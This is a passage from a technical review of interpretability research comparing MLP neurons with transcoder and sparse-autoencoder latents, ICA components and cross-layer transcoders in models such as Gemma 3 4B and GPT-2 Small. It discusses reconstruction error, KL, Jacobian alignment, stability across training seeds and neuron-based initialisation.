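If we ignore the mean and the learned weights of the normalisation, FVU is then 2(1 − c), which exceeds 1 whenever c is below 0.5. At c = 0.4, FVU is 1.2. Shrinking the pruned vector to 40% of its length would reduce FVU to 0.84 without changing the vector's direction.

Their remedy is a trained linear map on the pruned output yₖ:

ŷ = W yₖ + b = Σ aᵢ (W downᵢ) + b,

with the sum over the k neurons that remain. The neurons and their activations stay the same, and only the directions they write change. Suppose one neuron survives the cut, and another always has half its activation and does not. A map that sends down₁ to down₁ + ½ down₂ restores the missing contribution. But all 10,240 neurons share the same W, a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix, so the map can't correct each of them independently.

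Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried two larger corrections. One adds a skip connection like the skip transcoder's. The other adds the skip connection and an extra term for each neuron, with separate vectors for positive and negative activations. They report two main results:

- With the linear map alone, KL fell below that of the transcoders, and this held across models.
- The larger corrections lowered FVU further but did not improve KL.

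The paper is less consistent about how the neurons' FVU compares with the transcoders'. According to the main text, the neurons' FVU stayed substantially higher with the linear map, and the extra terms closed only part of the gap on Gemma 3 4B. An appendix places the transcoders' FVU between that of neurons with the linear map and that of neurons with a skip connection, which would mean that neurons with a skip connection beat transcoders on FVU as well. The appendix also reports higher KL for the transcoders than for "any neuron variant". This is hard to reconcile with the poor KL of untrained neurons in the main text, unless "any" means any trained variant.

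### Whether the transcoders had the same chance

Neurons with the linear map had an advantage over transcoders on KL because the map's training loss included KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained every correction on each layer's FVU plus a KL term scaled to match the FVU loss. They evaluated the transcoders on the same text and in the same way, but they don't report any such tuning or correction for them.

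Dictionaries can be tuned the same way. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* proposes a short fine-tune of this kind for SAEs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski took the scaling of their KL loss from it. They also trained and tested the corrections on the same web corpus, FineWeb, which could further disadvantage a transcoder trained on different text.

The comparison would be fairer with two more experiments, one that puts the same linear map after each transcoder and trains it with the same loss, and one that trains the neurons' map on FVU alone. If neurons still had lower KL in both, their advantage would be hard to attribute to tuning. If the transcoders matched them, the current result would mainly show that a short fine-tune lowers KL. A skip connection should also be added to both sides or neither, since Paulo and colleagues found that it reduced the loss increase from transcoders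 too.

Unequal tuning doesn't affect comparisons among the neuron variants, because all the corrections were trained the same way. Those comparisons are good evidence that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily improve predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and infer that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but the terms that lowered FVU without lowering KL were linear maps and neuron corrections, not transcoder latents. Average KL would also miss latents that matter only in rare contexts.

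The result weakens *Circuit Tracing*'s case against neurons. Much of the neurons' high replacement error came from using the original down-projection after removing most of the neurons, and one small matrix per layer was enough to fix it.

### Weights, training and storage

Gemma 3 4B gives a sense of the sizes involved. Its MLP has three matrices, each connecting 2,560 dimensions to 10,240 neurons:

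3 × 2,560 × 10,240 ≈ 79 million weights

A transcoder with 262,144 latents has an encoder and a decoder:

2 × 2,560 × 262,144 ≈ 1.34 billion weights

The table gives the extra weights for one layer, leaving out biases and thresholds.

| Units | Extra weights | Relative to the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons, or top-k neurons without training | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k neurons with a linear map | 6.6 million | 0.08 |
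| Top-k neurons with a linear map and skip connection | 13 million | 0.17 |
| PCA on the MLP output | 6.6 million | 0.08 |
| ICA on the MLP output, reading and writing maps | 13 million | 0.17 |
| ICA on the MLP activations, reading and writing maps | 210 million | 2.7 |
| Transcoder with 262,144 latents | 1.34 billion | 17 |

ICA's two maps are small at the MLP output or in the residual stream, where vectors have 2,560 dimensions, but at the MLP activations, which have 10,240 dimensions, they are larger than the MLP.

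Transcoders for all 34 layers have about 46 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the model they describe. At 16 bits per weight, they take up about 91 gigabytes. Running one is slower than running the MLP. The encoder computes a dot product for every latent to determine which are active, which takes about 671 million multiplications per token, compared with 79 million for the MLP. Some of that work goes to latents that are rarely or never active. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, at a layer two thirds of the way up Gemma 3 4B, a third of the latents in the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoder never activated on their sample of text.

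Training requirements vary even more. Liu and Han report that the original Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's SAE collection for Gemma 2, contains hundreds of SAEs with tens of millions of latents. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the collection required about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute. These storage and compute totals cover SAEs for many layers and sites, not a single dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained single-layer transcoders on 400 to 490 million tokens, roughly a tenth or less of what each Gemma Scope SAE used. Their settings for the neuron corrections work out to about 164 million tokens.

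For ICA, Liu and Han used one million activation vectors per layer, sampled at random positions from documents of up to 1,024 tokens. That is thousands of times less data than a Gemma Scope SAE needs, but the difference in computation is smaller because ICA goes over the same data many times. Their best run on GPT-2 Small took 2,741 iterations across the 12 layers, or about 230 passes over the data per layer. PCA needs only one pass to estimate the covariance matrix.

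An analyst who downloads a public dictionary doesn't have to train one. Liu and Han object that public collections can't keep up with the number and variety of new models. For a new model, or an unusual site in an old one, the analyst has to train a dictionary or use units that take less compute to obtain.

Describing the units also costs money, and the cost grows with their number. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring by detection costs $590 per 100,000 units. At that rate, scoring every unit in Gemma 3 4B would cost about $53,000 for the transcoder latents, $4,100 for the sign-split neurons, and $1,000 for a complete set of ICA components at the MLP output, also split by sign. These figures exclude the cost of writing the descriptions. The analyst could save money by skipping inactive latents.

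### Getting ICA to converge

ICA needs little compute, but this is useful only if the fit converges. Liu and Han use FastICA, which updates all the directions repeatedly until they stop turning. For each component it tracks LIM, which in the usual implementation is one minus the absolute cosine similarity between the direction before and after an update. The standard rule accepts a fit only if LIM is below a threshold for every component. Liu and Han set the threshold at 0.0001, which corresponds to a turn of less than one degree.

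Besides a few extremely long vectors, the main obstacle in language-model activations is that a few components keep oscillating after the rest have settled. Under the standard rule, one such component is enough to reject a whole layer. Liu and Han made three changes:

1. They scale every activation vector to length one before centring and whitening.
2. If the standard rule fails, they accept the layer when the 95th percentile of LIM is below the threshold, and mark the components that haven't settled as unstable.
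3. If that also fails, they halve the number of components and fit again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed before any halving.

| Activation vectors | Raw, standard rule | Scaled, standard rule | Raw, with 95% fallback | Scaled, with 95% fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
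| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million vectors, scaling raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8, and the fallback added two more. Together, the two changes also cut total iterations by 21.5%. With 100,000 vectors, however, scaling did not change the number of accepted layers.

Convergence is a weak test of quality. In the first row, nine layers converged with only 1,000 vectors in a 768-dimensional space, compared with eight layers with a million vectors under the same rule. With so little data, ICA can find directions that reflect chance patterns in the sample. A better check would be to fit ICA to two separate samples and count how many components appear in both.

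The fallback and the halving also have drawbacks. In a layer with 768 components, up to 38 can be unstable under the 95% rule. Liu and Han keep these components for inspection but avoid relying on them for claims that depend on convergence. If a layer converges only with 384 components, its FVU on the scaled vectors is the same as for PCA with 384 components, because standard FastICA reduces the dimension by keeping the leading principal components, and rotating them doesn't change the subspace they span.

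ICA would probably be harder to fit to MLP activations because they have more dimensions. A million vectors provide about 1,300 per dimension in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, but fewer than 100 per dimension in Gemma 3 4B's MLP activations. Liu and Han did not test ICA on MLP activations or MLP outputs, though they suggest MLP outputs as a next step.

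## Evidence from comparing weights and retraining dictionaries

Analysts use explanation scores, probes and circuits to compare neurons and dictionary latents as alternative units, but the choice matters little when a latent has nearly the same weights as a neuron, because the two are then almost the same unit. Comparing weights shows how often this happens. Retraining a dictionary from a different random initialisation shows which latents reappear and which depend on the initialisation.

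### When a latent counts as a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that attribution graphs made of neurons and graphs made of transcoder latents often had matching nodes, with similar activating text, connections and effects on the output. To count such matches, they compared weights. A latent with encoder direction e and decoder direction d is neuron-aligned if, for one neuron i and one sign of its activation,

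cos(e, effective encoder of i) > τ and cos(d, ±downᵢ) > τ,

where the threshold τ is 0.6 or 0.7. (They call such a latent a "neuron feature".) Chance can't produce a match this close. With 20,480 random directions in 2,560 dimensions, the best cosine similarity to a given vector is typically only about 0.08.

In most of the transcoders Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the neuron-aligned latents form a visible cluster, but its edge varies between 0.6 and 0.9. Activation data support the stricter of the two thresholds. They took latents from seven layers of Gemma 3 4B whose decoders closely matched a neuron's, and tested how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the latent is active. When the encoder similarity was above 0.7, the median AUC was about 0.98 or higher. Between 0.5 and 0.7 it was only about 0.66, though just 15 latents fell in that range. A matching decoder therefore doesn't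 guarantee that a latent behaves like its neuron, and some latents that pass at 0.6 may not.

Even a latent that closely matches a neuron is more selective than that neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron-aligned latent was active about a third as often as its neuron, counting the neuron as active when it was among the top 32 neurons. This fits the explanation scores, where neurons were easiest to describe at their strongest activations.

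### How much of a dictionary matches neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives their results for the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which each have about 262,000 latents. "Activations" is the share of all latent activations that come from neuron-aligned latents.

| Model | Dictionary, layer two thirds up, τ = 0.6 | Activations, same layer, τ = 0.6 | Dictionary, later half, τ = 0.7 | Activations, later half, τ = 0.7 | Activations, earlier half, τ = 0.7 |
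|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% | 22% |

Neuron-aligned latents are a minority of each dictionary, but in later layers they produce about half or more of its activations because they are active far more often than other latents. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size, whether measured at a single layer with a looser threshold or averaged over the later half of the model with a stricter one. Their share of activations rises steadily with model size under the first measure but shows no clear trend under the second.

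Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the growing neuron-aligned share of the dictionary to the number of neurons, which rises with model size while the transcoder's width stays the same. The rise in neuron count explains only part of the increase at the single layer. From the 1B model to the 27B model, the number of neurons per layer grows by a factor of 3.1, while the neuron-aligned share of the dictionary grows by a factor of 6.3. The 27B transcoder has about 97,000 neuron-aligned latents for 43,008 sign-split neurons, which means that many neurons must have several latents per sign.

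In Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations starts near zero in the first layers and passes 50% around the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make copying them less useful for a transcoder. But in Qwen 3 1.7B, the average share fell from 26% in the earlier half of the model to 14% in the later half.

Neuron-aligned latents are also influential. In attribution graphs for nine transcoders, they made up at least 38% of the nodes in the last third of the layers. For Gemma 3 4B, their share was about 60% whether the graph included the 100 most influential latents per token or only the top ten. In the first third of the layers, their share was at most 33% and usually fell as the graph became smaller. The near-tie between neuron circuits and latent circuits is therefore less surprising, since many of the late nodes in a transcoder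 circuit are close copies of neurons.

A wide enough dictionary contains approximate copies of most neurons in a layer. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of the neurons were within 0.7 of a decoder direction in a TopK transcoder with 32,000 latents. The share rose to 93% with 256,000 latents and stayed there with a million.

No independent replication of these counts seems to exist yet. The closest check is Ye and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 2B, where only 5.7% of neurons had a decoder match above 0.9. At the same threshold, Shabalin and Piotrowski found matches for 56% to 86% of neurons, depending on dictionary width. The models and dictionaries differ, but the gap is large enough that an analyst should measure alignment in each dictionary instead of assuming it.

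### Jacobian alignment

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output well without responding to changes in the input as the MLP does. The Jacobian describes this response for very small changes. It is a matrix whose entry in row r and column c says how fast output coordinate r changes as input coordinate c changes. For the MLP and the transcoder it is, respectively,

J(x) = Σᵢ downᵢ (∇aᵢ)ᵀ, summed over all neurons, and

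J′(x) = Σⱼ dⱼ eⱼᵀ, summed over the active latents.

Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, with each flattened into one long vector. Because J′ is a sum over latents, an analyst can also compute the alignment for a subset of them.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found an alignment of about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for its neuron-aligned latents alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining latents. Late layers in six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders gave similar results. Keeping the same number of top neurons, with no training, gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders'.

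An alignment of 0.3 is low, because even after the best rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only 0.3² = 9% of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian. So by this test the transcoder is not very faithful, although its neuron-aligned latents are more faithful than the rest.

The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, uses a toy problem to study how a transcoder can diverge from the layer it imitates. The layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

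|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the input (2, 3) occurs very often. Near this point the layer returns its input unchanged, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix. A transcoder could reproduce the layer's output at this point exactly with a single latent that both reads and writes the direction (2, 3), whereas the layer has two active neurons. But the transcoder's output would not respond to input changes perpendicular to (2, 3), so its Jacobian alignment would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. If one latent replaced ten neurons in the same way, the alignment would be 1/√10, or about 0.32.

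By the same arithmetic, a latent that merges ten neurons loses alignment even if those neurons always act together on real text. This limits the test, because an analyst might want such neurons merged. The test is also partly biased towards neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian has one term per neuron and a neuron-aligned latent nearly copies one of those terms.

Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only this first-order response, and only in JumpReLU transcoders. They did not test larger interventions. Low Jacobian alignment is good evidence that a latent doesn't describe the layer's local computation, but it doesn't show that the latent's description of the text is wrong.

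### Training the same dictionary twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it separately on the encoders and the decoders, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

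Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine SAEs were compared for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Wider dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs.

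Shared latents had higher explanation scores on average, but some unshared latents were also easy to describe. One responded to definite articles and other common words in formal legal language, and its description scored 0.91. The latent matched to it in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

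A latent that doesn't recur may still reflect something real. For example, if some activations are spread evenly around a circle, one run might place three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The two sets span the same plane and fit the data equally well. But the closest latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of them count as shared under the matching rule.

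Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in practice. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream and estimated how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared. Most latents recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. Unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or next-token loss, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

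The unstable latents, however, concentrated in a subspace with fewer effective dimensions than that of the stable latents. Much the same subspace appeared in different runs, so these latents were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs learn different axes within this shared subspace. Individual unstable latents are therefore poor units of analysis, but the subspace they cover may still be worth studying.

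### What retrained transcoders have in common

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar test to transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They trained TopK transcoders (k = 64) at five widths, with two seeds per width. A latent is "stable" below if the run with the other seed contains a latent whose encoder and decoder both match it at 0.7. The fifth column is the difference between the second and the fourth.

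| Latents | Stable | Neuron-aligned | Both | Stable but not neuron-aligned | Activations from stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 | 29.6% |
| 65k | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 3,400 | 24.9% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 5,400 | 21.6% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 | 20.4% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 | 13.7% |

At every width, about nine in ten neuron-aligned latents are stable. A 32-fold increase in width only slightly more than doubles the number of stable latents. The largest dictionary has about 22,000 stable latents, close to the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that making transcoders wider is unlikely to uncover many more consistent units.

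Those two totals are misleadingly close, because slightly more than half of the stable latents in the largest dictionary match no neuron. The number of these unmatched latents grows with each increase in dictionary width, from 2,200 to 11,500. Wider dictionaries therefore find more consistent units beyond the neurons, but about 86% of activations in the largest one come from latents that the second run didn't reproduce.

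SAEs on the MLP output gave similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared both the encoder and the decoder of these SAEs with each neuron's down column, using a threshold of 0.5. A second run recovered 83.4% of the neuron-aligned latents and 1.2% of the others.

The result changes with JumpReLU. At a width of 262,000, Shabalin and Piotrowski's main TopK setup produced about 14,000 neuron-aligned latents and 21,000 stable ones, while a JumpReLU transcoder from a second codebase produced 13,000 and 67,000. At least 54,000 of the latter's stable latents match no neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they are. This contradicts their abstract's claim that only neuron-aligned latents correspond stably to something in the MLP, unless one treats recurrence across seeds as irrelevant. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders in the prevalence and Jacobian results also use JumpReLU.

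Some of the difference comes from the codebase, because a TopK transcoder from the second codebase had 28,000 stable latents. The gap between 28,000 and 67,000 is a fairer comparison of the two designs, though the JumpReLU transcoder was also sparser, with an L0 of about 30 instead of 64. The gap may come from how each design treats less useful latents. TopK always activates k latents, and the main setup kept about 895,000 of its million latents in use. JumpReLU training can switch latents off. In its million-latent run, 66% of the latents that matched no neuron ended up with decoders close to zero, while every neuron-aligned latent survived.

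Short training may also lower the counts. The TopK transcoders were trained on about 490 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, and overlap increased with training time in their experiments.

Training can easily miss real units, even in a test where the right answer is known. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated MLP to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. With the same architecture and width, the new MLP could have imitated the layer perfectly by copying every neuron, but it matched only 72.6% of them at a threshold of 0.7. At half the width, it matched 28.2%. So a unit may exist even if a dictionary fails to recover it.

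### Distance from the starting directions

Encoder directions start out random, and some change little during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each trained encoder direction with its initial one in a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents. The median cosine similarity was close to zero for neuron-aligned latents, so training had almost completely replaced their random directions. For the other latents, the median was 0.48, and many had a similarity above 0.8. Higher activation frequency didn't fully explain why the directions of neuron-aligned latents changed more.

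This helps to explain the instability across seeds, but it also means that the two findings are not independent. Suppose that two runs learn the same direction t for a latent, but each keeps a share c of its own random start r:

e = c r + √(1 − c²) t

The random starts are nearly perpendicular to each other and to t, so the cosine similarity between the two runs is about 1 − c². This is 0.77 at c = 0.48, which passes the stability test, but 0.36 at c = 0.8, which fails even though both runs learned the same thing. Leftover initialisation can also hide a match with a neuron. If t is exactly the neuron's effective encoder, the similarity to that encoder is √(1 − c²), or 0.6 at c = 0.8.

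Shabalin and Piotrowski accept that this makes their weight-based definition less robust. Starting the encoder at neuron directions also produces considerably more neuron-aligned latents, so the counts partly reflect how the dictionary was initialised. In a JumpReLU transcoder with encoders of the same initial length, most active latents moved far from where they started, whether or not they matched a neuron. The tendency of unaligned latents to stay near where they started is therefore specific to TopK training in this setup.

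### Line positions

Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the number of characters so far in the current line, which helps the model place line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar units in Gemma 3 4B. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and plotted each unit's average activity against character position.

At layer 20, they selected the eight latents with the cleanest peaks. Seven of them had a neuron that peaked at about the same position, and most of these seven also matched the neuron in their weights. The eighth latent's curve correlated above 0.7 with the curves of 462 neurons, none of which had a matching encoder, so similar curves are weak evidence without matching weights.

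The seven-out-of-eight result also comes from hand-picked latents at one layer. Across all layers, 142 latents passed a looser test for a peak, and only 27 of them (19%) were neuron-aligned. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider that test too loose, so it is uncertain what share of the latents that track position are neuron-aligned.

### Addition

The addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B allows a causal test. Removing the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified had about the same effect on accuracy as removing the 87 latents that write to the same subspace. Of those latents, 63 had decoders closely aligned with a neuron, and the other 24 matched less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski then removed the groups separately:

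| Latents removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely aligned latents | 75.2% |
| The 24 others | No noticeable drop |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

In their main text, Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the whole drop, down to 30.6%, to the neuron-aligned latents and say that only these have strong causal effects. The separate results don't support this. Removing the 63 aligned latents causes a drop of 19 percentage points, and also removing the 24 others causes a further drop of 45. The 24 seem to matter mainly when the aligned latents are missing, like a backup route. Shabalin and Piotrowski call them artefacts of incomplete training. That may be true of the dictionary, but the transcoder's account of addition is incomplete without them.

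### The word "red"

Some latents that don't match a neuron seem to combine several neurons usefully. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three relevant neurons in layer 22, all polysemantic. The table shows what the neurons' strongest activations have in common.

| Text | Neuron 5039 | Neuron 7405 | Neuron 10102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | Active | Active | Active |
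| "transparent" | Active | – | – |
| Other colour words | – | Active | – |
| "ted", "teddy" | – | – | Active |

None of the neurons is specific to "red", but any two of them together are. A TopK transcoder had learned latents whose strongest activations were all on "red". For one of them, the decoder direction was approximately

0.68 down₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 down₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 down₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 down₄₁₃₇.

The last two neurons respond to similar-sounding fragments and to the letter R. This sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent's decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The analyst can therefore study the latent as one clear unit instead of several ambiguous neurons.

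In the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder's graph for the same prompt, the relevant latents were instead close copies of the three neurons, and one of them still responded to both "red" and "transparent". How a dictionary is trained can therefore affect whether it separates the concepts that a polysemantic neuron responds to. It is also unclear whether the model uses "red" as a unit at this layer, as it is for the bigram latents that have no single-neuron counterpart.

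Some evidence suggests that such combinations are common. Shabalin and Piotrowski matched each latent in a TopK transcoder to the neuron with the closest weights. When the latent was active, that neuron was among the layer's top 128 about 64% of the time, compared with roughly 1% for a random neuron. At least one of the next three closest neurons was in the top 128 about 77% of the time. Most latents in this dictionary are not neuron-aligned, so many of the unaligned ones must depend on a few identifiable neurons, or at least be active at the same time as them.

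### ICA components and SAE latents

Liu and Han made a similar comparison in the residual stream. For each ICA component's writing direction, they found the closest decoder direction in a public SAE for the same layer. Most components had a moderate match, and a minority had either a very close match or almost none. This pattern held across layers in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

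They also listed the weakest, middle and strongest matches from a random sample of components in each model. The weakest had cosine similarities of 0.08 to 0.10, about what chance would give. The middle ones had similarities of 0.42 to 0.44, and the strongest 0.68 to 0.75. On the text that most strongly activated each component, the nearest SAE latent was inactive for all three weak matches and active for all the others.

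ICA has no sparse reconstruction objective, so a strong match with an SAE latent means that two different methods found nearly the same direction. This is better evidence for a unit than recurrence across seeds of one method, because those runs might share the method's biases. Comparing matched units can also reveal a wrong label. Liu and Han described one Gemma component as tracking narratives about women, while the public label for the matching SAE latent was about encouragement. In their test prompts, the latent's activation fell from 99.5 to 77.0 when they changed a woman to a man in the same positive sentence, which suggests that the public label was incomplete.

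A weak match between ICA components and SAE latents doesn't show which method is wrong. ICA has too few components to represent every latent, and an SAE may divide one broad component into several narrow latents. The comparison also leaves out neurons, so it can't show whether ICA would find the neuron axes.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, so a feature that persists through those layers needs only one latent, which can make a circuit shorter. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that letting latents write to several layers can also remove real steps from the explanation.

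Suppose one MLP turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later MLP turns "Texas" into "Austin". Ordinary transcoders need one active latent for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single "Dallas" latent that writes "Texas" at the first layer and "Austin" at the second. If "Dallas" always leads to "Austin" in the training data, both outputs are still correct and the sparsity penalty is lower. But the circuit now has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" that the model lacks. Changing "Texas" to "California" between the layers would change the model's answer, but the transcoder's latent would still write "Austin".

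Lange and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a toy model that computes Boolean logic and whose true circuit they knew. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. They also found cases in real language models where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour, though they describe this evidence as preliminary. The work began as a one-week project.

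One proposed check is to test the transcoder on inputs unlike its training data. In a reply to commenters, Lange agrees that this could be useful but says faithfulness requires more. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no test of their answers would distinguish them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for related signs in two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent, they measured the share of the decoder's squared length that goes to later layers. This share was typically above 80% for latents that matched no neuron, and about half for a group of neuron-aligned latents in late layers. Its correlation with encoder alignment ranged from −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the layer and model.

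They take this as a hint that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's computation. However, a latent that correctly represents a feature built up over several layers would also write to later layers and might match no single neuron. Telling the two cases apart requires intervening on the intermediate steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists how to reliably detect unfaithful cross-layer explanations as an open question.

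## How far the neuron basis should shape a dictionary

Anyone training a dictionary for an MLP must decide how closely to tie its latents to the layer's neurons. A strong neuron prior keeps each latent close to one or a few neurons, while without a prior the latents can take any directions that reconstruct the output well. The right strength depends largely on whether latents that match no neuron correspond to something the model uses.

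### Three starting points

Arora and colleagues would start with neurons and turn to a dictionary only where neurons fail. They argue that until researchers know what properties the true features have, it is prudent to learn as much as possible from the model's own units first. Neurons leave no reconstruction error, and an analyst can follow them through training without fitting a new dictionary at every checkpoint. Arora and colleagues also expect neurons to become sparser as gated and mixture-of-experts MLPs spread. The main weakness of this position is that neuron circuits are still too large to read, and grouping neurons, as Arora and colleagues propose, would again produce units made of several neurons.

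Shabalin and Piotrowski hold a milder version of this view. They doubt dictionaries can resolve superposition within a single MLP layer, but they found a few latents, such as those for "red", that are clearer than any neuron. They recommend comparing every dictionary with sign-split neurons at k of about 64, and considering neuron directions as the starting point for training.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and its later circuit work learn the units without tying them to the neuron basis. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) argue that if concepts are directions in superposition, dictionary learning is the natural way to find them, and neurons have no special status. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream and found latents that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. They also found that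 rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get a latent. This is the best argument against a strong neuron prior, because the number of neurons is fixed.

Learning a dictionary freely has drawbacks too. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. A 32-fold increase in width therefore produced only about 11 times as many live latents. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the latents capture the model's computation.

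Liu and Han propose fitting ICA first and using the result to decide where a dictionary is worth training. Early in an investigation, an analyst may only need to find a promising layer or a direction to edit, and a few thousand ICA components may be enough. This approach gives neurons no special role. Their comparison of ICA with existing public SAEs doesn't show whether ICA can predict where a new SAE would add most. To test that, researchers would have to fit both at many sites and check whether the sites where ICA does poorly are those where SAEs help.

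### Starting a transcoder at the neurons

Neuron initialisation is the gentlest way to impose a neuron prior. Shabalin and Piotrowski set each encoder direction to the effective encoder of a randomly chosen neuron and sign, and add 10% Gaussian noise so that copies can diverge. They initialise the decoder to zero and train the transcoder as usual. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 262,144 latents share 20,480 possible starting directions, or about 13 per direction.

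After training, 92% of latents had an encoder with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after random initialisation. For decoders, the share rose from 12% to 93%. The aligned latents accounted for 95% of activation mass, up from 65%.

These figures depend heavily on the threshold. In an appendix, Shabalin and Piotrowski require both encoder and decoder alignment to exceed 0.6, and only 30% of the latents in a neuron-initialised transcoder with k = 32 pass, compared with 8% in the randomly initialised one. Another 68% have an aligned encoder but not an aligned decoder.

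Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neuron initialisation reached the same loss faster and left fewer dead latents, especially in sparse transcoders with k below 64. It also increased the share of neuron-aligned latents at every width and sparsity they tried, in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The final dictionaries differed in accuracy, however. The table compares five transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Two of them impose stronger priors, one through an alignment penalty that favours latents resembling combinations of neurons, and the other through a parent-neuron design that ties each latent to one neuron. "Aligned" is the share of latents that pass 0.6 on both sides.

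| Training | k | Aligned | FVU | KL | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 32 | 8% | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Neuron initialisation | 32 | 30% | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Alignment penalty | 32 | 67% | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |
| Parent neurons | 32 | 44% | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| Random initialisation | 64 | – | 0.166 | 0.77 | 0.276 |

Neuron initialisation slightly worsened reconstruction and slightly improved KL and Jacobian alignment. Doubling k, the number of active latents, had a much larger effect on all three measures. An analyst who mainly wants a faithful replacement for the layer therefore gains more by allowing more active latents than by adding a neuron prior.

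### Why the aligned latents don't prove that neurons are correct

The 92% figure mostly shows that the encoders stayed near where they started. Adding noise of 10% of a direction's length still leaves an encoder with a starting cosine similarity of about 0.995 to its neuron. TopK encoders also tend to keep part of their starting direction even when it is random, so staying near the start is not by itself evidence that a direction is right.

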